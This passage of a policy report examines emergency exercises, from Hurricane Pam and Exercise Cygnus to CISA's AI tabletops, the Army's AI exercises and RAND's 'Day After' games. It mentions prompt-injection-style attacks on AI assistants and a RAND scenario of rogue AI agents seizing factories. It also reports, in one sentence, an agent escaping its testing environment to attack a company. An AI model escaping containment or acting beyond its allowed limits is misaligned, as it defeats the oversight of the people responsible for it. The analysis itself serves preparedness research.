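Money also limited what the workshops covered. FEMA thought the original proposal too expensive, and state officials cut six topics, including evacuation before the storm, which other studies had already examined. A follow-up session planned for September 2004 did not take place because FEMA could not find $15,000 for travel. Beriwal said the workshops never got to communications or to command and control.

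The clearest failure was in arranging buses. In July 2005 participants agreed that 600 buses and 1,200 drivers should be in place 50 hours before landfall. New Orleans had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers, and it had not finished negotiating with private transport companies. According to notes from the session, transport planning was less than 10% complete. The contractor delivered a draft transport plan two days before Katrina struck, and no level of government had arranged the buses.

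Responders did use other ideas from the exercise. Participants had planned a "lily pad" system, in which rescuers would drop people on the nearest dry ground and go back for more while other responders took those already rescued to medical centres. Rescuers used it in Katrina and saved thousands of people, and officials set up two of the three medical centres that the workshops had proposed. Moving people on to medical centres worked much less well, and many people waited on high ground for transport. Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006) reported that state and local officials defended the exercise by citing ideas like these.

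Beriwal, the head of the company paid to run Pam, also gave the exercise some credit for the evacuation. The planners had assumed that 36% of people would leave before the storm, and 80–90% did. Pam's projected death toll of about 61,000 may well have frightened officials into acting, but accurate forecasts and heavy news coverage would have done so too. The state had also cut evacuation before landfall from the exercise's topics. The high evacuation rate is therefore weak evidence that the exercise helped.

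The Senate committee concluded that the Hurricane Pam exercise had improved the response and would have helped more if officials had completed it earlier. That seems likely, though nobody can know how Louisiana would have managed without it. Rescuers short of boats, for example, might have thought of using dry ground anyway. *Hurricane Katrina*, which lists the committee's formal findings, adds that Louisiana should have considered filling the funding gaps itself.

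### Exercise Cygnus and COVID-19

Exercise Cygnus tested Britain's plans for a severe influenza pandemic over three days in October 2016. More than 950 people took part, from national government, the health service, local emergency partnerships and prisons. The scenario began in the seventh week of the outbreak, when a vaccine had been ordered but had not arrived.

Public Health England's report on Exercise Cygnus concluded that the country's plans and capacity were "not sufficient" for a severe pandemic. It listed 22 detailed lessons. Local planners doubted whether care homes and home-care services could take patients whom hospitals needed to discharge. Cygnus predicted this problem well. In the spring of 2020, hospitals discharged patients to care homes that were short of tests and protective equipment.

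By June 2020 the government had completed work on only eight of the 22 lessons from Exercise Cygnus. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which reported on preparedness in July 2024, found that ministers and officials had let much of the work lapse, partly because they had moved staff to preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. Cygnus did lead to draft emergency legislation, which helped the government write the Coronavirus Act quickly in March 2020.

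The Inquiry's more serious criticism was that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The national strategy assumed that the disease would be influenza and that the authorities could not stop it spreading. Cygnus tested how well they would manage the consequences, but not whether they could keep the disease out or contain it with mass testing and contact tracing. Officials made too little of an earlier, more relevant exercise. Exercise Alice, a smaller tabletop in February 2016, used MERS, which is caused by a coronavirus, and led to recommendations for work on quarantine and on tracking patients' contacts.

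Britain's heavy losses in 2020 do not show that Cygnus was useless, because officials carried out only part of its advice and the virus behaved differently from the one they had rehearsed for. Completing the other 14 lessons would probably have helped care homes, but nobody can say by how much. It would not have produced a testing system, which was not among the exercise's recommendations.

### The Boston Marathon bombing

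Boston is the usual example of exercises that helped in a real emergency. Two bombs exploded near the finish line of the marathon on 15 April 2013, killing three people and injuring more than 260. Everyone who reached a hospital alive survived. In 2011 and 2012 the city had held large 24-hour exercises called Urban Shield, in which police, fire, ambulance and hospital staff responded to simulated attacks. Most of the city's big hospitals are private, so their practice with public agencies resembled a joint exercise between government and companies.

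Ambulance crews spread the injured across several hospitals, so no hospital received more patients than it could treat. Crews and hospitals had rehearsed doing this, and it is reasonable to think the practice helped.

But Boston was also lucky in where and when the attack happened. Ambulances and a staffed medical tent were already at the finish line, and several of the country's best trauma centres were close by. Hospitals had fewer routine operations than usual because it was a public holiday in Massachusetts, and the bombs went off shortly before 3 p.m., when many hospitals change shifts and have two sets of staff in the building. A city that had never held an exercise might have done well under those conditions, but we could only find out by comparing Boston with a similar city that faced a similar attack without the drills.

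The police had also practised, but their response was more mixed. The Massachusetts after-action report criticised officers who went to the suspects' last stand in Watertown without being sent, and found poor weapons discipline there. Anyone who credits the drills with the survival of the injured should also count these police failures as evidence against the drills.

### Corrective actions that nobody follows up

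In Manchester, New Orleans and London, exercises identified real problems that officials then left partly or wholly unsolved. Auditors have found that governments often don't know whether they have solved the problems their exercises identify.

GAO reported in 2009 that FEMA had a national exercise programme and a system for recording corrective actions, but that officials did not consistently track what happened to those actions, even after exercises for cabinet-level leaders, who have the most power to get things fixed. In 2020 GAO found that FEMA had completed reviews of fewer than a third of the real disasters since January 2017 and still had no formal way to document and track the resulting corrective actions across the agency.

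Without a record of which actions an agency completed, researchers also cannot later compare the problems it fixed with those it left alone. That comparison would be stronger evidence than the case histories, because the same agency would face the same emergency with some lessons applied and others not. GAO's audit of the first Cyber Storm exercise at least made such a comparison possible.

Even complete tracking would not show whether anyone had learned from an exercise. *Disaster Exercises to Prepare Hospitals for Mass-Casualty Incidents* (Verheul, Dückers and colleagues, 2018) compared earlier and later reports on Dutch hospital exercises, 32 in all. The number of suggested improvements rose in six categories, fell in six and stayed the same in two, and the study could not establish that the crisis teams had learned anything. The number of suggestions is an imperfect measure of learning,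 since a better evaluator will find more faults. Only 30% of the suggestions related to the exercise's stated objectives, so it would also be hard to tell from these reports whether a team had met those objectives.

### Plans that reassure

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke argued that organisations facing disasters they know little about write "fantasy documents", plans that have little chance of working but persuade the public, and often the planners, that someone has the danger under control. The organisations do this by likening the disaster to something more manageable. They might, for instance, treat evacuating cities before a nuclear war as a larger version of evacuating them before a hurricane.

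One of his cases is the *Exxon Valdez*, a tanker that spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989. In their plan, the oil companies had promised to have equipment at the scene within five hours. The barge meant to carry it was out of service, and the equipment took more than twelve hours to arrive. Regulators had approved the plan, and the companies had used it as evidence that they could ship oil safely.

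An exercise can make a plan like this more persuasive. Clarke also studied the Shoreham nuclear power station on Long Island. County officials believed the area could not be evacuated in time and refused to help plan for it, so the plant's owner wrote its own evacuation plan. FEMA held an exercise of the plan in February 1986 without the county or the state taking part. Company employees did jobs the police would normally do, and stand-ins played local officials. The exercise could not test the main objection, that the real officials would not cooperate. A federal licensing board later found fundamental flaws in the plan, and the plant never operated commercially.

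Thomas Birkland, a political scientist, extended the argument to after-action reports in 2009. He thought many "lessons learned" documents existed mainly to show that somebody had done something about a disaster. Such reports are tempting to write because recommending clearer roles looks responsible without requiring anyone to spend money or meet a deadline.

Defenders of exercises reply that the people matter more than the plan. Beriwal quoted a maxim of emergency managers: "Plans are useless; planning is priceless." Officials who have worked through a crisis together know whom to call and what each other can do, even if events make the plan irrelevant. One Manchester responder recalled recognising colleagues from Socrates on the night of the bombing and agreeing that they had done this before. In studies covered by the 2020 review of infectious disease training, 80–90% of participants agreed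 that tabletop exercises build relationships. Dausey and Moore's *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness* (2014) noted that countries which had exercised together said this had helped them in the 2009 influenza pandemic. However, the study's own participants rated exercises lowest for identifying important gaps.

This reply is correct but limited. It suits joint exercises particularly well, because officials and company staff may otherwise never meet. But the benefit belongs to individuals and is lost when they change jobs, and relationships can't make up for missing resources or authority. The people at the New Orleans transport workshop knew each other and agreed on the number of buses, but the buses did not come. Good relations among the players also don't answer Clarke's objection, which is strongest against exercises that leave out whatever could show the plan to be impossible.

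### How little ten good drills prove

Even a perfect record in exercises is weak evidence if the record is short. Suppose an arrangement fails with probability *p* each time it is used, and that each drill is independent of the others. The probability of ten successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^10. To find the highest failure rate that the record leaves open at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05 and solve:

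*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

An organisation that has never failed in ten drills could therefore still have an arrangement that fails about one time in four. The limit comes down slowly:

| Drills, all successful | Highest failure rate not ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | about 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Hospitals failed 22% of the New York drills. If every hospital had that same chance of failing each time, and nearly all had two drills, about 19 of the 49 would fail at least once, and 19 did. The hospitals that passed every drill may therefore have been no better than the rest. A hospital with a 22% chance of failing each drill would still pass ten in a row about one time in twelve.

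We usually learn less from real exercises than the formula implies, because the exercises aren't independent. If the same experienced manager answers the telephone in all ten drills, always during office hours, the results mostly show how well that manager performs. The formula also gives the failure rate under drill conditions, and a real emergency may be harder.

Large exercises are too infrequent to solve this by repetition. Cyber Storm would need more than a century to reach 59 exercises at one every two years. An organisation that telephoned its emergency contacts once a week at a random hour would reach 59 tests in 14 months. It could learn a lot about whether people answer, but nothing about whether they would make a good decision.

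Exercises are much better at finding faults than at showing that none remain. If a call goes unanswered even once, the organisation can find out why. West and Gologorsky (2026) report in *Train as you fight*, an opinion piece on government cybersecurity, that exercises had revealed people missing from their documented procedures for reporting an incident. Such a gap can be corrected without a large sample of exercises.

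### Announced dates, friendly scenarios and self-marking

The calculation assumes that a pass is a real pass. Organisers can make passes more likely, often without meaning to.

Most large exercises have an announced date, so participants can clear their diaries and reread the plan. The exercise therefore measures how they perform when prepared. Unannounced exercises would remove this advantage, though there is little evidence that surprise makes a difference. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*, a 2026 study protocol, cites a Danish trial in which unannounced hospital inspections were no better than announced ones at detecting problems. Inspectors look at buildings, records and habits, which a hospital can't transform for a single visit. An organisation can much more easily make sure that the right person is awake on a particular night,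 so surprise probably matters more when testing whether contacts can be reached. A trial comparing announced and unannounced calls would be inexpensive and would show whether it does.

A friendly scenario is one that suits the plan, even if it is severe. The Cygnus scenario included hundreds of thousands of deaths, but from the disease that the plan was written for. Planners know their own plan best, so they tend to write scenarios that it covers. An overwhelming scenario is not necessarily better, because if everything fails at once, participants can blame the scenario and learn little about their own mistakes. The most useful scenario is probably one that the organisation could handle only if its arrangements worked as intended.

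Finally, organisers and participants often assess their own work, as in Quantum Dawn and the 2010 Cyber Storm. The Swiss study has the same weakness, because chief pharmacists helped to score their own departments. Evaluators can be biased towards good results or bad ones. An emergency manager who wants a larger budget has a reason to find serious gaps, and a consultant may hope to be hired to fix them. Outsiders can't easily correct for either bias if the report doesn't explain how the evaluators reached their conclusions, and Beerens found that Dutch evaluation reports rarely explained this.

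Independent evaluators would help, and so would measures that leave less room for judgement. In New York, for example, the evaluator recorded the time and whether the patient had a mask and a separate room.

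## AI exercises with government and developers in the same room

Joint exercises on AI are much newer than those in cybersecurity, finance or electricity. CISA held two tabletop exercises in 2024 on attacks on AI systems, and used them to write a guide to sharing information. The US Army has since run its own exercises with technology executives, but mainly to get their advice on how it should use AI.

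### Reston, June 2024

On 13 June 2024, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), the part of CISA that plans for cyberattacks with companies, led a four-hour tabletop exercise on AI security incidents at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. More than 50 AI specialists from government and industry took part. CISA called it the federal government's first such exercise with the private sector.

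CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity* reports that 15 companies took part, along with the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Department of Defense. The cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed. CISA's announcement named 13 companies, including OpenAI, several small firms that sell security products for AI, and Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, which sell access to AI models through their clouds. Anthropic and Google were not on the list, but it was incomplete, so they may have attended. Neither account mentions the US AI Safety Institute, then the Commerce Department's new body for testing advanced models. The officials who had thought most about how a model itself might do harm may therefore have been missing.

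CISA did not give reporters details of the scenario at the time but later posted it. Participants faced a cyberattack on an AI-enabled system, meaning software that relies on an AI model for part of its work. An executive at Palo Alto Networks, a security company that took part, described the scenario as the compromise of a critical AI system. Clayton Romans, JCDC's associate director, said the exercise explored threats that officials were already seeing, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*.

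The exercise had three modules. Players discussed what counts as an AI incident, what information each side would need from the other, and how companies and the government could best work together.

It can be hard to say what counts as an AI incident. Suppose a bank's customer-service assistant starts revealing other people's account details. The cause could be the bank's own software, a document that an attacker planted for the assistant to read, or a weakness in the model. The bank, its cloud company and the developer might each think someone else should report it. Romans told CyberScoop that part of the job was to build a shared vocabulary between companies new to the subject and those that had worked with JCDC for years.

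CISA's later playbook adapts the usual definition of a computer security incident to AI. It defines an AI incident as an event that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of another system that the AI enables or creates, or of information stored on either. Stealing a model from its developer or tricking the bank's assistant would count. If a paying customer asked a model for help making a weapon and it simply answered, the event would probably fall outside the definition, because the customer wouldn't have broken into anything.

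### San Francisco, September 2024

Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data and testing, hosted the second exercise at its San Francisco headquarters that September. Scale AI wrote that more than 90 experts attended from the government, the financial sector, technology companies and leading AI companies. The scenario was an AI incident in financial services.

This time, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the players tested a draft of the playbook, and they included operators of critical infrastructure who were building AI into their systems. Testing a draft is a better design than an open discussion, because people following a draft can discover that a step is missing, while a general talk about cooperation tends to end in agreement to share more. CISA published the final playbook about four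 months later, whereas the National Cyber Incident Response Plan took six years to go from its 2010 trial to a final version.

CISA's stated objectives were much weaker. Players were to "explore" opportunities for sharing information, "examine" companies' procedures, "identify" areas for improvement and "assess" what each side needed. FEMA's doctrine asks for objectives that an observer can check, and all four are too vague for that. Vague objectives were reasonable in June, when the participants were still agreeing on terms. By September they had a draft procedure to test, and CISA could have asked, for example, whether a bank using only the draft could work out whom to call.

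CISA's page for the series includes the first scenario but not the second, and it has no after-action report. Readers can see the finished playbook, but not which parts of the draft failed or whether CISA fixed them.

### The playbook, step by step

The AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook came out on 14 January 2025. CISA said about 150 specialists helped shape it through the two exercises. It is for the companies and agencies that work with JCDC, though others can follow it too.

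Suppose a developer finds that an intruder has used a stolen employee account to reach the servers that hold a model's weights. The developer first decides whether to tell CISA. If it does, it can use a checklist in the playbook, which covers what happened and when, how staff found out, which model and systems are affected, technical traces such as the intruder's internet addresses, the likely harm, and what the company has done so far. The developer can leave out whatever it doesn't know or doesn't want to disclose, so it can send an incomplete report early. This is sensible because organisations in the 2016 Cyber Storm exercise held back information until they fully understood the attack.

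The developer then sends the report to CISA by email or through the agency's online form, with a Traffic Light Protocol label that limits who may see it. The developer can also contact the FBI, which would investigate the intruder.

CISA checks the report and compares it with information from other sources. It may then warn other developers without naming the victim, publish an alert, bring in other agencies, or hold calls with the affected companies. Warning the other developers would probably be most urgent, because the same intruder might have stolen accounts there too.

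CISA describes these as actions it "may" take, so the developer cannot count on any of them. The playbook also sets no deadline for either side. A promise of prompt follow-up would have improved it, given the complaints about silence in Cyber Storm IX nine months earlier.

The developer's response is also voluntary. The playbook gives CISA no power to make the developer cut off an account, search its logs or withdraw a model.

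The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies legal protection when they share signs of cyber threats or ways to defend against them. Information that qualifies is exempt from freedom of information requests, regulators may not use it to punish the company that sent it, and sharing it does not waive legal privilege. The intruder's addresses clearly qualify, but test results showing that a model gives dangerous advice about biology probably don't, so a developer's lawyers would have more reason to object to sharing them.

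The act is also temporary, having lapsed for about six weeks during the autumn 2025 government shutdown, and is due to expire again in December 2026. In *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, Constantin (2026) expects company lawyers to have a veto over what firms share if the act is not in force. The checklist would still exist, but the developer in the example might then spend its first hours getting legal approval.

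### A participant's doubts

One participant, Lucas, thought the exercises had started from too broad a question. Lucas wrote in *Thoughts* that CISA did a great job of running the event and should hold more, but that "information sharing" covers too many situations for one protocol. A cloud company, a security vendor and an AI company have different customers and secrets, and they compete with some of the others in the room. The Justice Department and the Department of Defense also have different powers, so a company may gladly tell one something it would keep from the other. Lucas suggested that the main obstacle may be the perceived risk of sharing, which more channels would not remove.

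This criticism fits the earlier evidence well. In Cyber Storm, companies had channels for reaching the government but often kept quiet for legal or commercial reasons. The playbook partly addresses this by explaining the legal protections, but it gives a developer little reason to report a weakness that nobody else has noticed.

Lucas also asked whether an AI security incident is really different from any other. He thought existing procedures in fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare and finance could probably adapt to AI, although they might need to become faster. Other participants told Axios that an attack on an AI system would require a different playbook from a typical hack. Lucas is probably right about break-ins, since a stolen password at OpenAI is much like one at a bank and the same investigators could handle both. His argument is less convincing when the danger comes from what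 the model does for authorized users. Changing passwords would not help then, and somebody would have to decide whether to restrict the model.

### Contacts, authority and time

The clearest result of the Reston exercise concerns contacts. Romans told Axios that it had helped CISA work out whom to call at companies when an AI incident happens, and companies work out whom to call in the government. This was progress, since some of these companies had never dealt with JCDC before. But Romans, an organiser, was speaking within days of the event, everybody had spent the four hours in the same building, and nobody reported testing the contacts afterwards.

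The objectives and participants' descriptions in the published accounts all concern reporting, information sharing and cooperation. The accounts contain almost nothing about government authority over developers, and none mentions an order to a developer or a request that a developer refused. The table compares four kinds of AI emergency with what these accounts describe.

| Emergency | What the developer might have to do | Part of the 2024 exercises? |
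|---|---|---|
| Attackers break into an AI system | Report it and share technical traces | Yes, this was the main subject |
| Attackers use a model to hack somebody else | Cut off accounts and search logs | Participants discussed AI-assisted attacks, but no account describes these measures |
| A model causes harm without any break-in | Restrict or withdraw the model | Not in the published accounts |
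| Officials want a model restricted and its developer disagrees | Comply, negotiate or refuse | Not in the published accounts |

In the first row, the developer is a victim and wants help, so its interests are close to the government's and cooperation is easier to rehearse. In the last two rows, the developer may be responsible for the harm and could lose revenue or face lawsuits if it admits this. The 2024 exercises therefore dealt with the situations in which people were most likely to cooperate anyway. The situation in the third row occurred in the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke out of its testing environment and attacked another company.

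CISA had good reason to start with break-ins. Cybersecurity is its job, and the companies' security teams already used the same terms. It has no power to order a developer to restrict a model, so an exercise built around such an order might have ended in an argument about the law.

But CISA could have rehearsed one relevant power, which is issuing emergency directives to civilian federal agencies. In January 2024, after hackers exploited flaws in remote-access products made by the software company Ivanti, CISA gave agencies about 48 hours to disconnect them. It could presumably order agencies to disconnect a compromised AI service too. In an exercise, participants could have worked out who at CISA would sign the directive, whether agencies knew which of their systems depended on the model, and what OpenAI would need to show before agencies reconnected.

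Neither exercise produced a published response time, though times from a tabletop would have meant little anyway.

### The Army's exercises

The Army's two exercises involved more senior people from industry. The first, in September 2025, brought in about 15 chief executives and led to a project on using AI in military equipment, budgeting and supply chains. The second, AI TTX 2.0, took place at the Pentagon on 27 April 2026. The half-day event drew 14 senior executives from companies including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). Anthropic was not among the 12 companies listed in Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026).

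In the second scenario, a crisis in the Indo-Pacific in 2027 had escalated into cyberwar, and the enemy was using AI to attack Army networks continuously, faster than human defenders could respond. Although the scenario was an emergency, the executives' job was to suggest existing AI tools that could help the defenders, and the Army hoped to start trying some within 30 to 90 days. Companies that sell such tools have an interest in recommending them, though the head of Army Cyber Command said that none of his 19 points for follow-up was a specific product.

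Part of the discussion did concern decision authority. Breaking Defense reported that the Army is considering a "risk continuum", a policy on how much human involvement its automated defences need in different circumstances. Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's principal cyber adviser, suggested that commanders might accept more risk in a war than in peacetime. Such a policy would help to settle when an officer can let the Army's own AI act alone, but not what OpenAI or Google should do if the enemy was using one of their models.

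The Army's event was only loosely a joint exercise, because the companies took part as advisers and suppliers. A small change to the scenario would have made it a much better test of emergency arrangements. If the attackers had been renting an American model under false names, the Army would have needed the developer to find and close the accounts, and the executive who could approve this might have been in the room.

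### CISA's smaller role

CISA promised in January 2025 to update the playbook regularly. Jen Easterly, the director who made the promise, left within a week, when the administration changed, and CISA lost about a third of its staff that year. Nobody has published how many of the officials whom companies met in Reston and San Francisco are still at CISA. Even if most are, both sides would need to check a contact list drawn up in 2024.

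The AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, called for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute), to work with industry on adding AI to response standards and to the equipment that response teams carry. It also called for a clearing house for AI security information, led by the Department of Homeland Security, and for changes to the general playbooks that federal agencies follow after a cyberattack, so that an agency's head of information security would consult its chief AI officer. These preparations are useful, but the plan's recommendations on incident response did not include a joint exercise with developers.

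By 2026 CISA was struggling to keep a role in AI security. *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (Kelley, 2026) reported that in June officials were still discussing whether to let the agency scan federal networks with Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding software flaws. Anthropic had begun giving selected organisations access to the model in April. An agency can coordinate a response to an attack without having used the model involved, but its staff would find it harder to judge what the developer was telling them.

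CISA was "nowhere to be seen" when President Trump announced an AI task force in October to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and infrastructure operators, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). A month later, it was still absent from public discussions of the group. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported experts' warnings that without CISA the task force could stumble in its work with infrastructure operators. CISA has spent years getting to know these operators, largely through exercises like Cyber Storm.

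Leadership at the agency is also unsettled. Michael LoSapio, the nominee for director, avoided senators' questions about the agency's budget, staffing and priorities at his November hearing, according to Geller (2026), in *Trump’s CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*. Sabin (2026), in *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment*, described a leadership vacuum across the government's top cybersecurity posts.

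Moving the work elsewhere could turn out well, because CAISI tests advanced models, knows the developers' technical staff, and may be better placed than CISA to understand a harmful model. But companies need to know about the change. A developer following the 2025 playbook would report to CISA, which would then have to find the right person at CAISI or on the task force. At night, this could easily take several hours. Cyber Storm players were already unsure which federal body to coordinate with in 2020, when there were fewer to choose from.

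### Other exercises since 2024

It is unconfirmed whether CISA has held a third AI tabletop. The agency announced a tenth Cyber Storm for autumn 2026, with 2,000 participants, according to HSToday's *CISA’s Cyber Storm X Marks Two Decades of National Cybersecurity Preparedness Exercises*. The announcement mentions AI risks among the new challenges facing infrastructure but does not mention AI developers. It is also unconfirmed whether the exercise went ahead or any developer joined. Cyber Storm would suit AI developers well because it is a functional exercise and already includes the cloud companies that resell their models.

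The same uncertainty applies to CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general AI models. Several governments' AI institutes have held so-called joint testing exercises since 2024, but in these, researchers compare methods for testing models and do not rehearse an emergency. An exercise by the EU AI Office would be especially informative, because the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to make a company restrict or withdraw a model. Officials and developers could rehearse such an order and find out whether engineers could carry it out as written.

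Ordinary testing has produced at least one reported response time. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that CAISI had found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and that it had fixed them within one business day. CAISI evidently knew whom to tell, and OpenAI could act quickly. But this was an easy case, since the two were already working together, the flaws were OpenAI's to fix, and OpenAI did not have to withdraw the product. The reported time also doesn't show how quickly they would respond at night or on a weekend.

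Governments may have held other exercises in secret. A scenario involving stolen model weights or a foreign intelligence service would probably be classified, and developers would have commercial reasons to keep quiet about it. Some of their own preparation has become public only through press reports such as *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), which described the industry's worst-case planning. A secret exercise could still have fixed a contact list or settled who signs an order. Companies that were not invited could not know what had changed, even though one of their models might cause the next emergency.

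## AI exercises with only one side present

Governments and frontier AI developers have also rehearsed AI emergencies separately. In several exercises since 2025, players on the government side have discussed restricting a model or shutting systems down, options that the published accounts of CISA's joint tabletops hardly mention. But no developer was present to tell them whether its engineers could do either. Developers, meanwhile, have been planning in private for the aftermath of a catastrophe.

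### Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three tabletop exercises with senior officials, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe, the European arm of the American research organisation RAND, developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. The organisers drew on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks.

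In each session, 15 to 20 officials played members of a cabinet. In the first turn, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. In the second, a competitor released an open-weight model, which anyone could download and run. It was as capable as FlowGPT and had few safeguards.

The organisers made the first turn harder by having the players' own government fund FlowGPT's developer and back it in public. Ministers could not act against the company without admitting that they had governed it badly and accepting the political and economic damage of restricting a strategic asset. A minister who would readily restrict a foreign company's model might well hesitate to restrict this one.

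The officials debated when the pace and scale of the attacks would make them a national crisis rather than a routine problem for the cyber agencies. This took up time they could have spent responding, and they concluded that governments should agree on thresholds beforehand. US stock markets have such a threshold, a 7% fall that halts trading, but it relies on an index everyone can see. A threshold for AI-enabled attacks might have to use something like the number of hospitals that lose their systems in a day. Basing it on the AI model's role would be harder, because a hospital usually knows it has been hacked long before anyone knows what software the hacker used.

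The officials also had no baseline assessment of how exposed their infrastructure and government systems were to such attacks, so they couldn't work out what to protect first. That would make any threshold harder to set, because a minister who doesn't know how many attacks the country can absorb would struggle to judge how serious 50 in a day is. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) similarly advises policymakers to establish a framework for these decisions now, while the capabilities and timing of AI-enabled attacks are still uncertain.

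The officials also had no reliable way to assess FlowGPT's risks themselves and depended on the developer's assessment, which was voluntary and possibly biased. The ministers in the scenario were biased too, because their government had paid for the model and had an incentive to believe reassuring news about it.

Testing the model independently would have answered only some of the officials' questions. A government laboratory might show that FlowGPT can help someone break into a hospital network, but not how many criminals are using it to do so, whom they are attacking, or whether the accounts closed last week have reopened under other names. Officials need the developer's records to find that out, and in the exercise they had only what the developer chose to share. They wanted developers and government to exchange information in a structured way, and thought public funding and government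 contracts would give them the leverage to make this happen.

A government that funds a developer can attach conditions to the money, but European governments would have less leverage in most real cases, because the strongest models come from American companies that don't depend on European subsidies. RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* judges that Europe has "only limited leverage" in the AI value chain. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) calls for the EU to reduce its dependence on American frontier models, which would take years. Until then, a Dutch minister would have to ask a company in California for help or rely on the European Commission's powers under the AI Act. Grimm's *Getting frontier access* points out that European governments are still setting up institutions that could deal with American developers, and that Germany has only just announced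 an AI security institute.

Participants also disagreed about whether to share intelligence on the attacks only with a few trusted allies or more widely, possibly with adversaries. International negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. Participants were more definite about public warnings, and preferred to give specific, practical advice to the organisations most at risk rather than raise a general alarm or stay silent.

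### When there is no developer to ask

In the second turn, the officials lost the leverage they had in the first. The table compares what a developer could do about each model, assuming customers use FlowGPT on computers the developer controls.

| Measure | FlowGPT | Open-weight rival |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off the criminals | The developer closes their accounts | Criminals who run their own copies have no accounts to close |
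| Search the logs for victims | Possible, if the developer kept the logs | Any logs are on the criminals' machines |
| Tighten the safeguards | The change reaches every user | Criminals can keep the old version |
| Withdraw the model | Access through the developer ends | New downloads may stop, but existing copies still work |

The rival's developer might be willing to help and could still explain how the model works and where it tends to fail, but it couldn't stop anyone from using the model. A contact list of developers' emergency numbers would therefore be of little use in the second turn.

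Other companies could still help. A very capable model usually needs expensive chips, so some criminals would rent them from a cloud company. The company could cut these criminals off if it could tell them apart from the many legitimate customers running the same model. Websites that host the model's files could remove them, although this would only slow the spread. Otherwise the government would have to protect the targets. The officials' ideas included limiting who could use the AI model and staging mock attacks on critical systems. Limiting access works only while somebody controls the model, but a mock attack can reveal a weak system whichever model the criminals use.

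The open-weight turn also changes the value of the officials' decision in the first turn. If they had withdrawn FlowGPT, criminals could have switched to the rival, while security teams that used FlowGPT to find and repair flaws would have lost it. Withdrawal might still be right if it gave hospitals and power companies a few weeks to prepare. How much time they would have depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, which varies. In early 2025, OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek released comparable models, DeepSeek's with open weights, but within months OpenAI and Anthropic released considerably better closed ones. Assuming that an open-weight rival will match the leading model in the middle of a crisis is therefore pessimistic but not absurd.

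Curi cites a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which a hacker allegedly used both kinds of model in the same crime. The hacker allegedly used tools built on Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, to steal the data of tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers, then asked Anthropic's Claude Code where to sell it. Anthropic could close the account, but by then the hacker had the data. If the hacker was running a downloaded copy of DeepSeek's model, no company could have switched it off.

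### RAND's "Day After" games

The European sessions used a format called "Day After", in which players face a crisis in two turns, the second usually worse than the first. In the American versions, players typically act as the president's senior national security advisers. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports "hundreds" of simulations. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

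RAND ran a scenario called Robot Insurgency four times, starting in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the scenario, which begins with a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots and utilities that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is behind it. A week later, players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are taking control of factories.

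The players' preferred response depended heavily on who was behind the attack. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war, but if rogue AI agents were responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They could hardly prepare for war with China while asking for its cooperation, so they wanted a way to trace an AI-enabled attack to its source quickly. They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

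In every run, players wanted to shut down the dangerous machines without shutting down the rest. They thought the government was poorly equipped to do this and would need help from the companies that make and operate the machines, some of them foreign. Many also noted that most AI expertise is in the private sector, so analysing the rogue agents might require a partnership with AI developers. They were unsure how either arrangement would work. A robot manufacturer could have told them whether remote shutdown was possible, and whether it would still work after an attacker took control of the machine.

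These results are weaker evidence of how a government would behave than the setting suggests. Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. Only 17 were current or former officials, and 11 of them played in the same session. In another session, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs, so the sessions aren't strictly comparable.

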